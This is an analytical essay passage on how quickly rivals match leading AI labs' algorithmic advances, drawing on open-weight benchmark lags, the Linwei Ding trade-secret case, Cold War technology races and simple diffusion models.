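For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. The open model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a Claude model from November 2025. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute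 treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests.

Epoch AI has since published longer lags in its list *Open-weight models*. One comes from an index of about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Another comes from questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Measured by | What the models did | Period or date published | Lag |
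|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many kinds of test | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many kinds of test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks and network attacks | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks and network attacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
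| Epoch AI | Cyber tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show whether open models are falling further behind. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew by about a month, the institute's estimate of the cyber lag shrank, and the latest figures come from different tests.

### Why a matched score isn't a copied secret

All these lags end when one model scores as well as another, however its developer achieved that. If Birch had matched Alder's model by using ten times as many chips, the index would show that Birch had caught up, even though Alder's secret was still safe. Distillation can also let a developer match a rival's score without learning its secret.

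The lag can also overstate how long a method stayed secret, because a rival may know the method but lack the chips to use it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned a new method on the day a model came out might still need about three months to train a model with it. If so, training could account for most of a four-month lag.

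Chinese laboratories may also need few American secrets to keep up, because many can build on one company's copying. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation from people in the field: DeepSeek releases a base model nearly as good as the best, and the others close the remaining gap with further training.

Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Matching a closed model's score on a public test may therefore overstate what an open model can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, even claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is hard to check, because R1's 10.9 million downloads by September 2025 don't show what people used it for.

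A follower can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much less capable. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but by June 2026 the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

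The comparisons cover only models that developers have released or let others test. Companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the real gap may be wider than the measured one. A method that a laboratory uses only on internal models wouldn't appear in these figures.

### Advances that took longer to match

OpenAI's GPT-4 kept its lead for much longer than o1 did. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to ChinaTalk, and released it in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus significantly improved on it in March 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Meta released that model in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release and 23 months after its training ended. GPT-4 spent a record length of time at the top of Epoch AI's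 index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, but we can't tell how much this delayed its rivals, because they also used much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 26 times as much to train GPT-4 as Meta used for the largest Llama 2 model in 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek's base model scored higher than GPT-4 after training with less than a sixth of the computing power. A follower with good enough methods could therefore have matched GPT-4 with far fewer chips, but in 2023 nobody outside the leading companies seems to have had both the methods and the money.

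AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was also difficult to match fully. Working from only a general outline of the design, a small academic team got close within about seven months. Epoch AI, reading from a chart, puts the scores at 80.3% for the team's version, RoseTTAFold, and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day the team's paper came out, so it is unknown how long the team would have taken to close the remaining gap without it.

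### Leaks and the Linwei Ding case

Researchers carry algorithmic insights in their heads and can spread them by changing jobs, giving talks or gossiping with friends at other laboratories, and much of this is legal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an insight could leak, and the experts they consulted thought that even the least capable adversaries could easily exploit human and organisational weaknesses. Few such leaks are documented or can be dated, so court cases reveal only a small and unusual share of them.

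The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites prosecutors as saying that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

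Meanwhile a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, had offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. That November he circulated a document, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range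 of zero to six months.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The Ding case doesn't show how long copying takes. As with Su Bin's files on American aircraft, prosecutors had to prove that Ding took the secrets, not that anyone had built anything with them. Zhisuan also had little time to build anything, because a grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, four months after he circulated the plan. Even with every file, the company would have needed thousands of advanced chips and people who could make them work together.

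## How far the historical lags predict AI secrecy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pooled several historical technology races to help assess whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. The answer depends partly on how long leads in important technologies usually last.

### Two averages that disagree

Bostrom lists six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, and gives roughly how long the second country lagged behind the first in each.

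| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
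| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The six gaps average 26 months, but none is within ten months of that figure. Three are very short because both countries had been building rockets for years before either succeeded. When the United States launched an astronaut within a month of Yuri Gagarin's flight, for example, it used a spacecraft that was already in development. These three gaps show how close the race was, not how long copying took. The other three average 48 months.

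The gaps also depend on what counts as success. The table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to the single-stage Sloika test of 1953, but the 36-month gap fits the two-stage test of 1955. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin did, but Alan Shepard had already reached space without going into orbit. For intercontinental missiles, even which country came first depends on the milestone. A Soviet one launched the first satellite in 1957, so counting from the first flight would put the Soviet Union ahead.

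Brow's three cases (radar, the atomic bomb and stealth) average about eight years, roughly four times Bostrom's average. The atomic bomb is the only case on both lists, and Brow and Bostrom agree on its lag. Their averages differ because the rest of their cases differ, and because Brow counted nearly twenty years for stealth.

Bostrom also measures only the gap to the nearest follower. In his table, Britain got the fission bomb 7 years after the United States, France 15 years after, China 19 and North Korea 61. The shortest lag is the relevant one for a laboratory that fears losing its lead to anyone, but a government worried about one particular rival can't assume that rival will be the fastest.

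### Secrets missing from the record

Historians mostly write about secrets that mattered and that somebody eventually copied. Suppose five secrets leaked after two years and five others are still safe after twenty. A researcher who has heard only of the leaked ones will report an average of two years, when the true average is at least eleven. Real secrets that are still safe probably include cryptographic methods that no outsider has discovered.

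Relying on famous cases can also bias the average the other way, toward longer lags, because an advance that rivals match within weeks is rarely remembered as a lead. For example, the claim that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks is known only from hearsay. The well-known cases therefore tend to be secrets that lasted long enough to matter and then failed. We can't tell whether adding the missing cases would raise or lower the average.

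Even with a correct average, a laboratory couldn't tell how much time better security would gain, because a secret can end through a leak or through independent invention. If leaks alone would end a secret after an average of one year, rediscovery alone would end it after two, and both risks stay constant, then together they would end it after an average of eight months. Perfect security would raise the average to two years but no further, because it wouldn't prevent rediscovery.

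The age of a case matters too. Bostrom points out that China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and that Europeans learned to make porcelain more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Knowledge now spreads much faster, and he thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further. But he expects lags to have a lower limit, because a rival that has chosen a different approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

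### Which cases resemble AI?

Since the average is unreliable, it makes more sense to ask which historical cases share the features that set the lag in AI.

American export controls on advanced chips resemble Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium, since both try to deny a rival a scarce physical input. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, while a company with half the chips it wants can still train a weaker model, or the same one more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. A shortage of chips should therefore slow a follower without stopping it. A stolen method that needs a third as many chips would undo much of the controls' effect, similar to how the stolen plutonium design partly defeated Groves's effort.

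The lags for bombs and aircraft are probably longer than the lags for most algorithmic insights will be. Building plants took most of the Soviet effort on the atomic bomb, and a shortage of manufacturing skill slowed China's jet engines. A company that already has a large data centre can try a new training method without building anything. The searches for the hydrogen bomb idea and for secret ciphers are closer comparisons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Jet engines were hard to copy partly because they were complicated. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are simple, though an insight that consists of a long training pipeline is more like a jet engine.

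Tacit skill matters in AI as well. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* stresses research "taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth trying. A spy can't easily steal this ability. The paper cites the AI researcher Rohin Shah's report that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who have much better taste than beginners. Nobody has shown that the best laboratories have a similar advantage over their close rivals. If they do, a rival that had all their documents would still waste a larger share of its experiments than they do.

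Skilled people can move between AI companies far more easily than they could move from Los Alamos to Moscow. A new employer can hire them openly and consult them every day, whereas the Soviet authorities distrusted even the spies who moved to the Soviet Union. This should make AI lags shorter than nuclear ones. But movement can also help the leaders, who can offer higher pay to attract people who know the followers' methods. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

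The number of rivals also affects how long a secret lasts. If a single rival has a 20% chance of finding a method in any year, it will take five years on average. If ten rivals each have the same chance and work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one finds it within the first year. AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in the 1970s, but only a few companies have enough chips to test an idea at full scale, so the number of serious rivals may be small.

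Finally, AI developers usually sell what they make. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to work out part of a model's design from its test results, its answers and how quickly it responds. Even when they can't, they learn that the advance is possible and may try harder, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Rivals had a demonstration of o1 and a general description of its method, and they needed only months to match it. When outsiders didn't know there was anything to find, as with public-key cryptography and the attack on DES, they took between three and sixteen years. AI's larger research community would probably shorten those times, but the comparison suggests that a laboratory gains more time by hiding an advance completely than by hiding only how it works.

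### Are the secrets decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets could decide the competition between the United States and China, and that American laboratories were giving them away. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and that other techniques added further gains. If American laboratories could keep several years of this progress to themselves, the advantage would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as many chips. By comparison, he thought export controls raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold.

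He gave more weight to a second argument. Laboratories were running short of training text, and he expected that a rival without new methods, such as reinforcement learning, would then make little progress however many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner described laboratories in which thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Researchers talked at parties, and a spy could look through office windows. He predicted key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. But he thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

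Aschenbrenner's estimate that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as many chips depends on a long lead. At the rate of progress he assumes, a laboratory would need about two years of wholly secret work to gain a tenfold advantage and four to gain a hundredfold one. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. The gap could be short because the secrets leaked, as he predicted, or because rivals could easily find the methods themselves. The best-documented case suggests the second explanation, since DeepSeek had published a central part of its reasoning method seven months before o1-preview came out. Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be important, but a good rival could develop the method without stealing it.

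*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying would matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that present techniques will eventually produce AI that transforms the world if developers make their networks large enough. There would then be no equivalent of the plutonium bomb design to steal, and followers would mainly lack chips and money. Spies could still supply useful details about preparing data or assembling the computing power. Gwern Branwen, a prominent supporter of the hypothesis, has warned against underestimating the "tweaking and special sauce" needed to repeat such work.

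The available figures don't fully support either side. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and fivefold from computing power, which multiply to fifteenfold. If each doubling counts equally, algorithms supply about 40% of that growth. But the two gains aren't independent, since Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more as computing power grows. A follower short of chips would therefore gain less from stealing such an innovation than its owner gains from using it.

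Slow theft also achieves less, because insights stay useful for anywhere from weeks to years. If a spy service took as long as the Stasi did with the memory chip, many insights would be out of date when they arrived. A service with permanent access to a laboratory's messages would avoid this delay. Security that only occasionally interrupts that access might protect the short-lived insights but do little for the long-lived ones.

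### Turning months into computing power

The historical lags are easier to compare with a shortage of chips after converting them into computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then

advantage = 3^(*s* × *t*)

where *t* is the length of the lead in years and *s* is the share of progress that the leader manages to keep secret. An advantage of 3 means that the follower needs three times as much computing power to match the leader.

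| Length of lead | All progress secret | Half secret | A tenth secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1 year | 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 81 | 9 | 1.6 |

If AI secrets lasted as long as the present gap between open and closed models, they would be worth at most 1.4 times the computing power. If they lasted four years, as long as the Soviet lag on the atomic bomb, they would be worth up to 81 times. That figure assumes a yearly gain of 3. The earlier figure for four years was 64 because it assumed that the required computing power halves every eight months, which is a yearly gain of 2.8. Such a small difference in the rate changes the result enough to be a good reason not to take the longer projections literally.

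Like the earlier estimate, the calculation applies the whole field's rate to a single laboratory and assumes that the follower discovers none of the secret part during the lead. It also assumes that the rate will continue and is the same for small and large models. Its most important assumption is that more chips can make up for a missing method. If Aschenbrenner is right that some future methods will have no such substitute, the table does not measure their value.

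The table suggests that chips currently matter more than secrets for ordinary improvements. A follower whose computing power grows fivefold a year makes up a 1.4-fold disadvantage in less than three months. A tenfold shortage of chips, about what Epoch AI describes for some Chinese companies, is equivalent to about two years of wholly secret progress. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a shortage that large, partly because the leaders can copy the followers too. It also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to do a lot of research despite copying.

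The conversion also helps to judge Bostrom's worry about world domination. In a reply published in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to overpower everyone else. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If computing efficiency translated directly into productivity, which is a generous assumption, this would take more than eight years of wholly secret progress at the historical rate. A team with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredfold gain, which would take about four years.

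### A follower that learns as it goes

Real followers don't wait in ignorance and then catch up all at once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns from the leader continuously. The follower's progress each month is

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is what it achieves through its own research, *G* is the gap in capability between it and the leader, and *δ* is the share of that gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It includes any way that the leader's knowledge reaches the follower, so it doesn't separate spying from reading published papers.

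The model is easiest to follow if we simplify it by holding *a* constant. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and stops advancing. Each month, the follower gains 3.3 points through its own research and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap through diffusion.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
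| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

At its starting speed the follower would have caught up in six months, but it takes twelve. It has less and less left to learn from the leader, and has to finish on its own research. The time it needs is

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap at the moment when the leader stops. This formula also shows what better secrecy would achieve. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion in the example, the follower would need about 16 months instead of 12. If the leader stopped diffusion altogether, the follower would need 30. Partial secrecy adds surprisingly little, because the follower can still learn a lot while the gap is wide.

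In the full version of Gan's model, where research speeds up as computing power grows and AI models improve, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The lag also shrinks with time. If both sides stopped for two years while their stocks of chips kept growing, a follower that then secretly resumed work would catch up in less than six months.

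Gan's 81% is an estimate derived from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that the follower is about six months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. Gan calculates how much diffusion would make both judgements true. In the simplified version, changing the six-month lag to four months raises the share from 80% to 94%, and changing it to eight months lowers it to 58%. If the follower needed only six months to catch a stopped leader, the same method would imply that it was learning nothing from the leader.

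The assumption that a wider gap always brings faster diffusion is also doubtful. Bostrom compares a follower to a racing cyclist, who benefits from riding behind the leader but loses the shelter if he falls too far back. Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests the same, and the Stasi's stolen information helped most in the industries that were already closest to West Germany's. Gan's equation may describe a strong follower a few months behind fairly well, but it probably makes catching up look too easy for a weak one several years behind.

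### If AI does the research

The historical lags come from a time when people did the research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to use their best models to speed up their own work, and in April 2026 it thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet large.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that faster research would make secrecy more valuable. In his model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations is ahead, even if the rest of the world together invents far more. He expects leaks and spying to continue at about the usual rate if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A three-year lead would then equal 30 to 300 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

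But faster progress can also shorten a lead. Suppose a project holds 100 private ideas, and everyone else publishes 100 equally useful ones a year. A rival with only the public ideas is a year behind. If the others publish 1,000 a year and the project still holds only 100 private ideas, the rival is only about five weeks behind. The leader keeps its one-year lead only if its own secret research speeds up as much as everyone else's research.

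The length of the lag therefore depends on whose research AI speeds up, and on which parts of the work. Suppose a four-month lag consists of one month of search and three months of training, and AI makes research three times as fast but can't shorten a training run.

| Whose research AI speeds up | Lag in months | Advantage in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 4 | 1.4 |
| The leader's | At least 4 | At least 3 |
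| Both | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| The follower's | 3.3 | 1.4 |

If AI helps both sides equally, the lag gets shorter but the advantage still grows, because the leader makes new discoveries faster while the follower waits for its model to train. If training also became three times as fast, the lag would fall to six weeks and the advantage would return to 1.4. The example leaves out that the leader also has to train models to test its ideas, which would slow it down too.

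The row in which AI helps only the leader is the most worrying, and a company could create that situation by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Bostrom gives an example of how such a lead could grow. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, and another three to reach a strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later and works at the same speed. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival's system starts driving most of its own improvement. A six-month lead could be decisive during such an acceleration, even though it would hardly matter at a steady pace.

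A lead could also last after its secret is out, even without self-improving AI. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about a model of economic competition, widespread use of a system produces data that improves it, which leads to more use. A rival could then copy the method and still lack the data.

Keeping advances internal also prevents rivals from responding to them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a risky technology. When each firm can see the other's progress only after a delay, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This makes it harder for both to hold back, since either could gain by secretly racing ahead.

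Hidden progress also makes measured lags too short. If a laboratory uses a method internally for six months before releasing a model, and a rival matches the model four months after that, the copying lag is ten months, but a comparison of released models would show four. By the same conversion, ten months of wholly secret progress is equivalent to having 2.5 times the computing power at the historical rate, and nearly 16 times if AI has tripled the leader's pace.
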